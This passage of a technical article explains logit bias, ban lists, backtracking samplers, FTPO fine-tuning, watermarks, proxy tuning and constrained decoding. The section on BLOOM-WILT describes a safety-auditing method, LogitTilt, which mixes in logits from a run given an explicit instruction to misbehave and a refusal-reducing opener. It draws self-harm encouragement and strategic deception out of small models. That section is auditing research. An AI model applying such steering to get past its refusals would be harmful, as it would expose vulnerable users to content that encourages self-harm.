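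A sequence ban covers only one way of splitting a phrase into tokens, so the model can still write the phrase with different tokens. The ban also takes effect only at the last token. To stop "voice barely above a whisper", the software waits until the model has written "voice barely above a" and then bans " whisper", so the model has to finish the cliché with the next best word.

### Going back to where the phrase began

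Backtracking addresses both weaknesses. The software lets the model write freely and searches the resulting text for forbidden strings, whichever tokens produced them. When it finds one, it deletes the text from the start of that string and generates again from there. ExLlama, a program for running language models on home computers, offers this for fixed strings.

The Antislop Sampler, which Paech and colleagues developed to remove the stock phrases they call "slop", uses the same idea with an adjustable strength. It keeps a record of the tokens the model has generated and the probabilities at each step. When a forbidden pattern appears, it returns to the pattern's first token and lowers that token's probability:

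p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

The strength s runs from 0 to 1. The penalty factor 10^(−10s) is approximately e^(−23s), so it is equivalent to a logit bias of about −23s at that position. A strength of 0.2 corresponds to −4.6, 0.4 to −9.2 and 1 to −23. The sampler then applies a min-p filter and draws again. If it draws the same token despite the penalty, it allows the phrase at that position to avoid an endless loop.

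Paech and colleagues illustrate the rule with a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the ban list. The penalty strength is 0.2, and min-p removes any candidate less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one. After writing "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. The penalty cuts "Tapestry" to 0.0099, but "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as probable, so min-p removes it. The sampler then writes "Tapestry" because it is the only candidate left.

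A stronger setting would change the result. At a strength of about 0.23, "Mural" passes the filter. At 0.4, "Tapestry" falls to about 0.0001 and, if these are the only two candidates, is sampled about one time in six. Above about 0.43, the filter removes "Tapestry" instead. The paper describes a strength of 1 as effectively a hard ban, and in practice it is one. Because the factor of 10^−10 is finite, the banned token could still survive, but only if every alternative were extremely improbable.

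Working with strings also solves the "catatonic" problem. The paper's software ignores capitals and matches only whole words, so "cation" does not trigger a ban on "cat". The penalty on a forbidden phrase's first token can still affect other words that start with that token, but only at the position where the phrase appeared.

The sampler also accepts regular expressions, which describe a pattern of text instead of a fixed string. They can match sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y", which no list of tokens could capture because X and Y can be anything. In a test on Qwen3-4B, a small model that overuses this construction, banning the pattern reduced its frequency to zero.

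### How the methods compare

Paech and colleagues compared their sampler with ordinary token bans on gemma-3-12b, an open-weight model from Google. They had the model write 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts and compared its vocabulary with human writing. The character name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as frequent in the model's stories as in the human writing. They used this comparison to build lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns, then generated 1,000 new texts for each method and list. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to grade the writing on criteria such as spelling, coherence and repetition.

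The unmodified model scored 67.8 out of 100 for writing quality. Banning tokens with a bias of −100 lowered the score to 28 with the longest list, and the researchers considered the method unusable even at 2,000 patterns. The output was repetitive and incoherent, with spelling and grammar errors. The sampler removed every pattern on each list and scored slightly higher than the unmodified model.

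The collapse shows what happens when a ban blocks the first token of each of thousands of phrases. It is weak evidence about short lists, such as the one for em dashes, and the paper itself describes 8,000 patterns as excessive for most uses. The judge was also a language model, and the paper calls for human readers to repeat the assessment, but the gap of about 40 points is far too large to attribute to one judge's taste.

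Even perfect suppression blocks only the phrases on the list. New overused phrases can emerge once the first set is gone, so the authors' automated process runs at least twice.

They also tested whether the sampler still allows a banned phrase when the user asks for it, by instructing the model to write a 500-word story that used the phrase exactly three times. With a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90 per cent of banned phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them in these. The requested phrases probably got through because an explicit demand for exact words leaves the alternatives with much lower probabilities than "Mural" had in the tapestry example, where the same strength makes "tapestry" unlikely.

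The main drawback is speed. Each time the sampler goes back, the model must regenerate part of the text, and with long lists this can happen hundreds of times in one answer. Throughput fell by 69 per cent with 1,000 patterns and by 96 per cent with 8,000. Part of the loss comes from the implementation tested, which checks the text only after each chunk, so the model often writes several more tokens before the software detects a forbidden phrase. Building the sampler directly into vLLM would reduce this waste.

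The version for hosted models also needs the provider to return log-probabilities, because it draws replacements from the candidates listed with them. It therefore cannot work through, for example, Anthropic's compatibility layer, which does not return log-probabilities.

### Training the ban into the model

Fine-tuning avoids the slowdown by changing the model itself. Paech and colleagues developed Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), which trains the model on the sampler's corrections. Each training example contains the text up to where a banned phrase began, the token that started the phrase, and several acceptable alternatives. If the text so far is "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

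Training widens the logit gap between each alternative and the rejected token. If the gap is Δ and the target is m, the penalty for each alternative is

log(1 + e^(m − Δ))

A weight reduces this penalty as the gap approaches the target, reaching zero once the gap gets there. With the default target of 2, this happens when an alternative is about 7.4 times as probable as the rejected token. Two further penalties keep logits near their original values, but let those of the rejected token and its alternatives move more freely than the rest.

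In one run, the logits of the rejected tokens fell by an average of 3.9, those of the alternatives rose by 1.2, and the rest hardly changed. The model had in effect learned a soft bias of about −4 that applies where a banned phrase is likely to begin. A fixed bias vector cannot do this because it lowers the same tokens everywhere.

The paper compared FTPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. Both methods used the same data from gemma-3-12b, but DPO had only one alternative per example.

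| Method and list size | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Long-story score | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

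FTPO removed more of the patterns than DPO and did much less damage, especially in long stories, where repetition can build up. On a school mathematics test, the original model answered 88.8 per cent of questions correctly, the FTPO versions 87.6 to 88.9 per cent, and the DPO versions 84.7 to 86.4 per cent.

DPO's results depend partly on its settings. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, increasing the parameter that keeps DPO close to the original model reduced the loss of quality to below 1 per cent, but DPO then removed only 75 per cent of the patterns, compared with 94 per cent for FTPO. FTPO also depends on its safeguards. When the cut-off at the target gap was effectively disabled, writing quality fell to 19.6 and the model began repeating single words.

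The method also worked unevenly on other models. With lists of 1,000 patterns, it removed 89 per cent from Mistral-Small but only 66 per cent from Llama-3.3-70B. The Llama model was more prone to repetition after training, so the researchers changed only its final layer, the matrix that produces the logits.

A model trained with FTPO runs at its normal speed and needs no ban list, but it still produces some banned phrases. If a string must never appear, developers also need software that checks the text itself.

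## What behaviour can a fixed bias vector produce?

A fixed bias vector can change a text's style, its length, and how answers begin and end, because some tokens help or hurt in almost every context. It cannot supply the right number or fact for a particular question, because the token to promote depends on the prefix.

### Reading level and politeness

A fixed bias vector can influence style because much of style is word choice. An and colleagues built a table of token scores from news articles written at three reading levels. A token's score is the difference between its log-odds in texts at the target level and its log-odds in the other texts, divided by the standard error so that rare tokens do not get extreme values. The table stays the same throughout generation. At each step, the program takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest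 scores.

With Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o judged 84.5 per cent of the texts to be at the intended level, compared with 37.1 per cent for prompting alone. Prompting was a weak baseline because this version of Llama had not been trained to follow instructions. Three human readers recognised the intended level in 63 to 78 per cent of cases (chance was 33 per cent). On politeness, the method scored 77.2 per cent and prompting 56.7 per cent.

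The effect came from the scores themselves. When the researchers aimed for elementary texts but used the table for a different level, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 9.5 per cent. Accuracy also depended on the size of the bias. At 1.0, it averaged only 64.7 per cent across the three levels, and above 1.5 it fell again because the bias began to favour tokens that fit the context less well.

This method is slightly more flexible than a fixed vector, since the shortlist changes with the prefix.

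### The ideal bias at each step

Cohen and colleagues worked out what a truly fixed vector can achieve for any goal that a program can score. They start from a standard objective in reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for good outputs:

average reward − τ × KL(new model, original model)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The number τ sets how large the penalty is for departing from the original model, so a high τ keeps the new model close to it.

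The best solution multiplies the original probability of each complete text by e^(r/τ), where r is the text's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This can be turned into a rule for single steps. For a prefix h and a candidate token y, let Z(h, y) be the average of e^(r/τ) over all the ways the original model might finish the text after h and y. If ℓ(h) is the list of original logits, the ideal next-token probabilities are

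softmax(ℓ(h) + log Z(h, ·))

The ideal bias on token y is therefore log Z(h, y). The accuracy experiments replace e^(r/τ) with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so Z(h, y) is the probability that the original model reaches the right answer after choosing y. If it succeeds 60 per cent of the time after one token and 30 per cent after another, the ideal bias on the first token is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69.

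A fixed vector δ matches this ideal only if

log Z(h, y) = δ(y) + c(h)

for every token and every prefix the model can reach. The constant c(h) may differ between prefixes, because softmax ignores a number added to all logits. The difference between two tokens' ideal biases, however, has to be the same everywhere.

This condition easily fails in arithmetic. After "2 + 2 =", the token " 4" should get a much higher bias than " 5", but after "2 + 3 =" the reverse is true. A single vector has to use the same difference between the two biases in both places. The condition is closer to holding for a token that starts an irrelevant web link, because such a link is rarely useful anywhere in a solution.

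### How much improvement the theory guarantees

Cohen and colleagues also prove a minimum for the improvement in average reward, J:

J(with δ) − J(original) ≥ (V/R) × (1 − e^(−R/τ)) − R × ε × √(T/8)

Rewards run from 0 to R, and T is the number of tokens in the text. V is the variance of the reward among the original model's answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The error ε is the largest distance between the fixed vector and the ideal correction at any step, measured across the whole vocabulary after allowing for the constant c(h).

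The expression before the minus sign is a lower bound on the gain from the ideal correction. It is zero when V is zero, because a model whose answers to a prompt all earn the same reward has no better answers to promote. The amount subtracted is the reduction in gain from using one vector everywhere, and it grows with the length of the text.

The bound guarantees very little for long answers. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, V cannot exceed 0.25. If T is 1,024, √(T/8) is about 11.3, so the bound guarantees a gain only when ε is below roughly 0.022. That limit applies to the combined error over a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and a fixed vector is unlikely to meet it. The theorem gives the conditions that favour a fixed vector, but experiments are needed to show whether one works.

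### Learning the vector from sampled answers

The estimation method needs only sampled answers, their rewards and the probabilities of the sampled tokens. The developer has the original model answer many prompts, scores each answer and picks random positions in it. For each token y, the program then computes

Ẑ(y) = (1/M) × sum of e^(r/τ) / p(y | prefix)

where M is the total number of sampled positions and the sum runs over those where y appeared. Dividing by the token's probability corrects for the model's own habits. Without the division, common tokens would score highly just for being common.

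The bias on y is log(α + Ẑ(y)), minus the average of this quantity over the vocabulary. The small constant α limits the effect of weak evidence and keeps the bias finite for tokens that never appeared. For MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the researchers sampled 64 answers per problem and 128 positions from each answer.

The estimate is noisy for rare tokens. A token drawn at a probability of 0.001 counts a thousand times as much as one drawn at a probability of 1, so one lucky answer can give an irrelevant token a large bias. Only 28.5 per cent of the vocabulary appeared in the samples, and all other tokens received the same baseline value.

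### Results against fine-tuning

On MATH, the learned vector raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 30.3 to 33.1 per cent, or about 140 more correct answers on 5,000 test problems. The 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap. The gain on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, was smaller. A simpler vector with only 32 values, each shared by a group of similar tokens, scored close to the original model.

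On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, accuracy rose from 22.2 to 28.9 per cent, or from 10 to 13 correct answers out of 45. Fine-tuning led to 14 correct answers. The sample is too small to rank the methods or even to establish that the vector helped.

The fine-tuned comparison used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices, with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. It adjusted about 10 million numbers, against 128,000 for the vector. The difference was much clearer when the researchers rewarded short answers instead of correct ones. They selected settings that kept accuracy close to the original on separate validation problems, then measured the average length of answers on MATH:

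| Model | Original length in tokens | With fixed vector | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 316 | 299 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 941 | 864 | 466 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,018 | 1,018 | 276 |

The vector shortened Llama's answers by 8 per cent, while fine-tuning halved them. The vector had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B. These tests capped answers at 1,024 tokens, so nearly all of Qwen's answers must have reached or come close to that limit, with or without the bias. A stronger length reward shortened Llama's answers further, but eventually made the model stop too early and lose accuracy.

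### Which tokens gained and lost

Cohen and colleagues measured how much the accuracy vector changed each token's log-probability at the positions where the biased model used that token. The average change was positive for 137 tokens and negative for 5,602.

The tokens that the vector raised most included the end-of-text token and " Problem", which the test software also treated as a signal to stop. The vector also raised small digits, solution openers such as "We" and " Since", and symbols that mark off formulas. The tokens it lowered included " Question", " Examples", " Lesson" and " Moreover", along with first names, pieces of web addresses and arbitrary numbers such as 846. In effect, the vector discouraged the model from drifting from its solution into a new exercise or leftover web page text. The scoring program counted an answer as wrong if it could not extract a result, so part of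 the gain on MATH may come from tidier endings instead of better mathematics.

The vector achieved this almost entirely by promoting tokens. Its lowest value was about −0.00025, far too small to suppress anything. The 5,602 tokens lost probability because softmax shifted it to the tokens with positive biases.

The vector for short answers favoured "Use" over "Using" and a single line break over a double one. It also made " Check" less likely, which saves tokens but can remove a useful verification step. Its most strongly promoted token was "Personal", which the paper attributes to scraped web pages rather than any connection with brevity.

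### A single opening token

Much of a vector's effect can come from the first token of the answer. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a vector that they added to the final hidden state of Qwen2.5-Math-7B at every step. Multiplying this vector by the output matrix gives one fixed number for each token in the vocabulary, so the vector works almost like a logit bias, except that a normalising step before the multiplication makes its strength vary with the context.

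The vector raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 14.3 to 29.4 per cent, about half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, which reached 43.8 per cent. It mainly made "To" more likely as the first word. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, around three-quarters of the vector's gain.

The best opening for Llama-3.1-8B was "Step", though the gain was smaller. Under greedy decoding, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector did some harm later in the answer, where it still applied but was no longer needed.

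Moving the vector deeper into the network made it more effective. A single vector at one of Qwen's middle layers reached 40.0 per cent, and a set of vectors, one per layer, reached 42.9 per cent, close to full fine-tuning. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), an earlier paper with the same first author, found that vectors at every layer matched or exceeded full fine-tuning in several tests on four models.

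These vectors are as fixed as a logit bias and contain far fewer numbers than Cohen and colleagues' vector. But later layers combine them with information from the prefix, so the same vector can raise one token's logit in one context and a different token's logit in another.

### Penalties on "wait"

Reasoning models often use words such as "wait" and "alternatively" in their long trains of thought when they check a step or change approach. A fixed penalty on these words can change how long a model reasons. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), a penalty on "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and similar words reduced the number of tokens with little loss of accuracy on MATH problems at any level of difficulty. Inserting one "wait" also raised the probability of another about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions, so preventing the first can prevent several more.

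But a penalty on a word discourages necessary changes of approach as well as pointless ones. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) proposed lowering the logits of switching words for a set number of tokens after each new line of thought begins. When *SmartSwitch* (2025) tested this on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose only from 28.9 to 31.3 per cent. That paper's own method, which takes account of whether the abandoned idea was promising, reached 40.0 per cent.

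A little information from the context can also make a ban safer. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) banned "wait" only at steps where the model gave it a low probability, because low-probability uses were more often needless confirmations of a correct step. With a probability threshold of 0.3 or below, outputs became shorter and performance held up.

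### Biases for finding harmful behaviour

Safety researchers can use logit bias to bring out rare behaviour before a model is released. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) extends BLOOM, an automated auditing tool in which a second language model generates scenarios, plays the user and scores the conversations for a behaviour such as encouraging self-harm.

Their comparison included a fixed vector called TokenBias. To build it, they asked the audited model to list words associated with the behaviour, recorded its log-probabilities for the next token, and multiplied them by a chosen strength. They then added the result to the logits at every step.

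LogitTilt, their main method, uses a correction that changes with the conversation. It runs the audited model twice at each step, once normally and once with an instruction to show the behaviour and a short opening phrase that makes refusal less likely. It then samples from

softmax(log p(normal) + β × log p(instructed))

where β sets the strength. The program also excludes tokens to which the normal model gives a probability below 0.0001, so the output stays fairly plausible for the unmodified model. WILT combines LogitTilt with a search for better user messages.

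The main test looked for encouragement of self-harm in Qwen3.5-4B across 100 scenarios. The scores are averages of the judge's rating, converted to percentages. The ordinary method drew eight conversations per scenario, and the others had about the same computing time:

| Method | Score from Gemma judge | Score from Claude judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 51.0 | 44.3 |
| TokenBias (fixed vector) | 64.7 | 44.9 |
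| LogitTilt | 99.5 | 96.0 |
| WILT | 100.0 | 94.1 |

TokenBias had an advantage in the first judge's scores, but it disappeared when Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same conversations. In one example, the biased model described a "'hollow' and 'hollow' feeling". The vector made the answer sound darker without reliably making it encourage self-harm, and the two judges apparently scored that darker tone differently.

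Context explains only part of the large gap between TokenBias and LogitTilt, because LogitTilt also gives the second run an explicit order to misbehave. Sampling from that run alone, without the plausibility filter, scored 99.0 per cent. LogitTilt adds a way to find versions of the behaviour that the normal model could produce itself. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, ordinary sampling needed between 11 and 898 tries per scenario to match the average score of a single LogitTilt reply.

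The method depends heavily on the model being audited:

| Model and behaviour | Ordinary sampling | LogitTilt | WILT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, political bias | 84.3 | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, strategic deception | 67.6 | 98.4 | 97.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, political bias | 74.5 | 73.7 | 80.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, self-harm | 34.6 | 47.4 | 32.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, strategic deception | 72.6 | 67.0 | 70.4 |

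Skapars and Manino suggest that Gemma sometimes refuses even when instructed to encourage self-harm, which leaves LogitTilt with little to steer towards. All four models they tested were small, so the results may not apply to the largest systems.

### Watermarks

A watermark uses thousands of small biases to mark a text as machine-written while changing its content as little as possible. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) introduced the best-known version. At each step, the software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The division looks random to anyone without the key. The software then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.

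Someone with the key can detect the watermark by reconstructing the lists and counting the green tokens. If half of the vocabulary is green, about half of the tokens in ordinary text will be green, while watermarked text will contain clearly more.

*Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026) shows that the odds rule applies to the green list as a whole. With a δ of 2 and an even split, the probability of drawing a green token rises from 0.5 to 0.88. In 200 tokens, about 176 would be green instead of 100. Chance typically moves the count by only about seven, so the watermark would be easy to detect.

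The bias has little effect where the model is nearly certain of the next token. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.999. If it is red, a δ of 2 raises the combined probability of the green tokens only from 0.001 to about 0.007. If it is green, the model would almost always have chosen it anyway. Averaged over the two cases, the chance of a green token is 50.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in unmarked text. This protects quality where only one word will do, but it also makes predictable text, such as a standard legal clause, hard to identify as watermarked.

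The green list normally changes from step to step. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) describes a variant that keeps the same list throughout, which makes the watermark a fixed bias vector. In either version, a larger δ makes detection easier but distorts the text more, because the model uses green words more often.

Newer systems avoid the distortion by changing how the sampler makes its random choice. vLLM added a watermark of this kind in September 2026. *Watermarking in vLLM* (Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz, 2026) explains that a sampler can draw a token by adding a random number to each log-probability and taking the highest total. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, each token is chosen exactly as often as its probability implies, so a token with a probability of 0.57 is chosen in 57 per cent of draws.

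vLLM computes these numbers from a secret key, the last four tokens and the number of the candidate token. Without the key they look random, so the model's distribution stays the same. With the key, a detector can recompute them and check whether the text contains unusually many tokens that received high numbers. Near-certain tokens still carry almost no signal, because they win whatever number they get.

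In tests on Qwen3.5-27B, mathematics, programming and instruction-following scores with and without the watermark differed by 1 to 2 points, which is within the margin of error. The guarantee covers only a single draw. When the same four tokens recur, the watermark reuses the same random numbers, which can make separate answers more alike than they would be with fresh numbers.

### Biases from a second model

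A second model can read the prefix and compute a new bias vector at every step, which removes the main restriction on a fixed vector. DExperts (2021) uses two small models for this, one trained on text with the desired quality, such as polite language, and the other on text with the opposite quality. It raises the logits of tokens to which the first model assigns a higher probability than the second, and lowers the logits of tokens to which the first assigns a lower probability.

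Proxy tuning, introduced in 2024, uses the same idea to imitate fine-tuning. *CoSteer* (2025), which tests it for personalised writing, describes it as an adjustment to the large model's logits based on a small model before and after fine-tuning:

large model's logits + (small tuned model's logits − small original model's logits)

The theory of the ideal bias explains why proxy tuning can work. If fine-tuning fully optimised the objective that Cohen and colleagues start from, the tuned model's logits would differ from the original's by exactly log Z(h, y), apart from a constant at each step. Proxy tuning estimates this correction from a smaller pair of models. The estimate can favour " 4" after one sum and " 5" after another, provided the small tuned model's predictions distinguish the two sums.

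The formula requires all the models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes. The researchers used two versions of OLMo2-1B, one with further training and one without, to steer Llama-3.1-8B. The combination consistently did better than either Llama-3.1-8B or the further-trained OLMo2-1B alone.

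*ProxyThinker* (2025) applied the approach to mathematics problems with images. Guidance from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model raised a larger model's score on the MathVision test to 40.3 per cent, about the level of a fully trained 32-billion-parameter model. That score came from the best of 15 guidance strengths, so it slightly overstates the result, but the standard setting gave 39.2 per cent. At high strengths, performance moved towards that of the small model because its influence began to outweigh the large model's.

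The second set of logits can also come from the same model with a different prompt, as in LogitTilt. Xia (2025), in *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation*, ran a model with and without a passage that encouraged stereotyped answers, then subtracted a multiple of the difference in logits. On Llama-3.1-8B, stereotyped answers fell from 61.5 to 16.5 per cent at the highest strength tested, but the share of answers unrelated to the question rose from 1.7 to 19.5 per cent. At a strength of 1, the formula gives back the logits from the run without the passage, so the share of stereotyped answers should be close to that run's 18.5 per cent. The paper reports 31.7 per cent, so its results call for caution.

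A correction that changes with the context works only as well as the model that supplies it. When Skapars and Manino steered Qwen3.5-4B with the difference between two runs of a smaller model, one normal and one with the harmful instruction, the self-harm score fell from 46.8 per cent under ordinary sampling to 22.0 per cent. An and colleagues' fixed table also beat DExperts on reading level, which DExperts matched no better than chance.

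These methods also require more computation. DExperts and proxy tuning run two additional models at every step and need logits for the whole vocabulary. A fixed vector adds almost no computation, and a developer can send one with an ordinary request to any service that accepts logit bias and allows enough entries.

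## What can a mask guarantee about the output?

If the software computes the mask correctly at every step, every completed output fits the chosen format. The mask can't guarantee that the model will complete the output, or that the contents will be true.

The bans discussed so far remove particular tokens, but the model can often write the same word using different tokens. In constrained decoding, the developer instead specifies which outputs are allowed, and at every step a program permits only the tokens that can still lead to one of them.

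### How a parser builds the mask

The description defines a formal language, which is a set of strings that follow fixed rules. Developers usually write the description as a grammar or a JSON schema. JSON is a text format that pairs field names with values. A schema lists the fields an output must have and the type of each value.

At each step, the software does the following:

1. A parser reads the text so far and tracks which rules of the grammar apply at this point.
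2. The software works out which vocabulary tokens could come next and still leave some way to finish a valid string.
3. It adds negative infinity to the logits of all other tokens.
4. The sampler draws from what is left.

The end-of-text token is available only when the text is already a complete, valid string.

Suppose a shop's software asks a model whether a payment went through, and the only valid outputs are `{"ok":true}` and `{"ok":false}`, without spaces. The model has written `{"ok":` and would most likely continue with a quotation mark, to answer "yes":

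| Next token | Probability | Can it lead to a valid output? | Probability after mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` | 0.60 | No | 0 |
| `true` | 0.20 | Yes, with `}` | 0.54 |
| `false` | 0.10 | Yes, with `}` | 0.27 |
| `true}` | 0.05 | Yes, it completes the output | 0.14 |
| `null` | 0.03 | No | 0 |
| `t` | 0.02 | Yes, with `rue` and `}` | 0.05 |

The token `true}` spans two grammar symbols, the value and the closing brace, while `t` covers only part of one. Software that compared whole tokens with grammar symbols would wrongly reject both. The parser checks characters instead, so it accepts all three token sequences that produce `{"ok":true}` and rejects "yes" however it is spelled.

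An ordinary parser or compiler can't do this job unaided, as Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, explain. It judges finished text, and `{"ok":` is not valid JSON, although it is a perfectly good start. Constrained decoding needs a test for the prefix language of L, the set of all beginnings of valid strings:

prefix language of L = all strings s for which some continuation s' makes s + s' a string in L

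Testing every token in a large vocabulary at every step would be slow. In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) first build a table of the grammar symbols each token could complete or begin. In their example, the symbol B is an "a" followed by b's, the symbol C is an "a" followed by c's, and valid text alternates between B and C. At the start, the token `aba` completes a B and begins a second symbol. That symbol must be a C, so the mask allows `aba`, but the next character then has to be "c". For simplified grammars of Go, Java and Python, their program took between 25 seconds and four and a half minutes to build its tables, and then 5 to 32 milliseconds per mask.

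### The guarantee

*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves that a mask can guarantee that every output ending with the end-of-text token belongs to a formal language L. The guarantee holds if, at each step, the mask allows only tokens that keep the text a prefix of some string in L, and allows the end-of-text token only when the text is already in L.

The text stays in the prefix language after each token the sampler draws. The sampler can draw the end-of-text token only once the text is valid, so any output that ends with that token is valid.

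This argument doesn't depend on the logits, so the guarantee holds for a weak model, at a high temperature and after a hostile prompt. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, distinguish what the decoder can emit from what the model makes likely. Prompting, fine-tuning and soft biases make an invalid token less likely, while a mask removes it however high its logit. Alpay and Senturk note that the probabilities of the remaining outputs then generally differ from the model's own conditional distribution.

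How a developer writes the grammar doesn't affect the guarantee either. Alpay and Senturk show that two grammars for the same language produce the same masks, but one may need far more computation. They compare two grammars that both accept any string of a's and b's. The work per token stays constant with one grammar, but with the other it grows with the square of the text's length in software that tracks every possible parse.

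### How exact are real engines?

The theorem assumes an exact mask, but the masks in real software are often inexact. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of error. An under-constrained engine allows outputs that the schema forbids, which breaks the guarantee. An over-constrained engine blocks some valid outputs, which may include the right answer.

The study collected about 10,000 schemas from real software. It tested four open-source engines with a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and the schema features of OpenAI and Gemini with the companies' own models. The table gives shares of all schemas in a collection. Medium schemas have 30 to 100 fields and hard ones 100 to 500.

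| Engine | Function calls: valid output | Medium: valid output | Hard: engine accepts schema | Hard: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 90% | 38% | – | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 69% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 57% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 52% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 29% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 12% | 9% | 9% |

OpenAI rejected nine out of ten hard schemas but produced valid output for the ones it accepted. XGrammar accepted the most schemas but produced valid output for only 41 per cent of them. OpenAI's approach is easier for developers to work with, because an error at the start is less trouble than invalid output later.

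Some of these failures come from slowness rather than a faulty mask. Geng and colleagues stopped any generation that took more than 40 seconds, and timeouts account for most of Outlines' poor results. The official JSON Schema test suite separates the two problems better. It has 45 categories of features, each with examples of valid and invalid data. XGrammar let through invalid data at least once in 38 categories, Outlines in eight, llama.cpp in seven and Guidance in one. But Outlines failed to process at least one schema in 42 categories and llama.cpp in 37, so they had fewer chances to let invalid data through.

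Park and colleagues also found that SynCode, another engine, masked valid tokens when given a Go grammar. XGrammar could not process their Java grammar, and it crashed or ran forever on the Python and Go grammars.

Both studies date from early 2025. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five small models with Outlines and XGrammar and found no invalid output from either. Without a mask, the same models gave valid output in 79 to 100 per cent of cases. But Chavan used only 14 schemas, too few to test the rarer features that caused problems in the earlier studies.

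Testing cannot prove that a mask is exact, because most schemas allow an unlimited number of outputs. A developer who relies on the guarantee should still run a separate validator on the finished text, which takes very little compute.

### Outputs that never end

The theorem covers only completed outputs. A text field in JSON can normally hold any number of characters, so the mask always allows one more. If the closing quotation mark has a probability of 1 per cent at each step and 200 tokens remain before the length limit, about 13 per cent of outputs will hit the limit inside that field. The user then receives only the beginning of a valid output, which most software can't read.

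As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues point to earlier work in which the mask can also account for the number of tokens left and exclude every token after which no valid ending would fit. This guarantees a valid ending if some valid output fits the limit, but it may force a text field to close in the middle of a sentence.

A mask that checks only whether a token fits locally can lead to a different kind of dead end. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) warns that such a mask can allow a token that has no valid completion. An exact mask excludes these tokens by definition. Ctrl-G, the method on which *Meta-Ctrl* builds, goes further and weights each token by its estimated likelihood of leading to a valid completion.

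### Valid outputs with wrong contents

In the payment example, `{"ok":true}` is valid whether or not the customer has paid. In Chavan's tests, a mask fixed some errors and left others. For example, two models read a receipt correctly but wrote the prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks, where the schema required numbers. The mask forced them to write numbers, and the numbers were right.

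Another task asked for two function calls, to search the web and send an email. Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search, with or without a mask, because the schema required just one call. With XGrammar, Llama-3.2-1B made both calls, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan's scoring gave this full marks because it checked only that the required fields were present. A stricter schema could have required the second call, but it could not have ensured that the email made sense.

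*XGrammar-2* (2026) reports results on BFCL-v3, a larger test of function calls:

| Model | Valid arguments, no mask | Correct calls, no mask | Valid arguments, with mask | Correct calls, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22% | 6% | 100% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 33% | 100% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | 100% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52% | 46% | 100% | 86% |

The mask helped every model, mainly because many calls had failed only because of their format. Even with the format guaranteed, the smallest model got two-thirds of its calls wrong, and the largest model got one in seven wrong. Benchmarks that only check whether outputs are valid miss these errors. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) makes this point about JSONSchemaBench's coverage figures and scores the accuracy of individual values instead.

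### What the checker has to track

A mask can enforce more than format if the program that computes it has more information. Constraints fall into a rough order according to what that program has to track:

| Constraint | What the program tracks | Example of what it can enforce | Example of what it misses |
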